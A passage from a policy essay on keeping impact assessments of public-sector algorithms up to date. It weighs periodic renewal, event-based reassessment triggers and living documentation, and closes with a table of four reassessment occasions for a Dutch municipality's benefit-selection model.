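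As with the Dutch police's search profiles, the people who want the system would have to ask for it again. The workload would be manageable. If five people met for five hours a year to reassess each of the 1,424 algorithms in the Dutch register, the meetings would take 35,600 staff hours, or about 21 full-time jobs across more than 500 public bodies. The greater danger is that renewal would become routine, because a manager with twenty renewals due in December will probably sign all of them.

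Re-assessment triggers require a new assessment after certain events instead of on fixed dates. A full FRAIA after every monthly update would take about 250 full-time staff by the same calculation, and nobody would do it carefully. A trigger therefore has to be limited to the updates that matter, such as those that raise a group's false alarms above a set limit. Suppliers would have to announce updates in advance, which deployers can require in their contracts. In the FRAIA's guidance, Gerards and colleagues tell teams to consider the effect of a supplier's updates when agreeing on ownership and control, but they do not require a notice period.

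Statistical triggers can give false signals. If the municipality checks its figures every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false signal each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year when nothing changes. After two or three false signals, staff will start to ignore the triggers. The municipality could set a stricter limit for each check or confirm a signal on a second set of files, but both would make it slower to detect a real change.

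Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, propose a document that is updated as the system changes. They argue that assessments of algorithms have inherited the fixed form of the environmental impact statement (EIS) without its strengths, such as the duty to answer public comments. Under their proposal, designers would state how they expect a system to behave, then log every change and what happened afterwards. They would also add regular measurements on standard tests and a way to sort complaints from users.

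The log would help anyone investigating a problem later, because they could match a rise in complaints with a particular update. But Mehta and colleagues propose the method without testing whether organisations would keep it up, and the completed FRAIAs give little reason to think they would. The municipality would also learn little from general tests of language models about false alarms among its own residents.

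A living document can easily become a checklist that never ends. Month after month, an official could enter "Version 4.7 installed, no change in risk" without running anything. Frequent updating might even be worse than none, because a recent date at the top of the page suggests that somebody has looked. Fewer entries, each with a measurement that someone could check, would be more useful. For the benefit model, the municipality could limit itself to four occasions:

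| Occasion | What the municipality does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new version | Runs the old and new versions on the same files before switching | False alarms of both versions, by country of birth |
| Live errors cross the published threshold | Returns selection to caseworkers and looks for the cause | The cause, and who approved a restart |
| Staff want to use the scores for something else | Does a new FRAIA for that use | A separate assessment |
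| Two years have passed | Lets the approval lapse unless the alderman renews it | The figures on which the alderman relied |

The environmental record is a weaker guide to updating than to earlier parts of the procedure, because roads do not change every month, as AI systems can. But the causes of poor follow-up, too little money and no penalty for neglect, also apply to updating. Two years after Article 27 takes effect, probably fewer than one in four deployers whose supplier has replaced the underlying model will have added new error rates to their assessment. That figure is very uncertain. It is much more certain that most assessments will still describe the version the deployer first installed. Regulators could check this easily by asking deployers for the version number in the assessment and the one now running.
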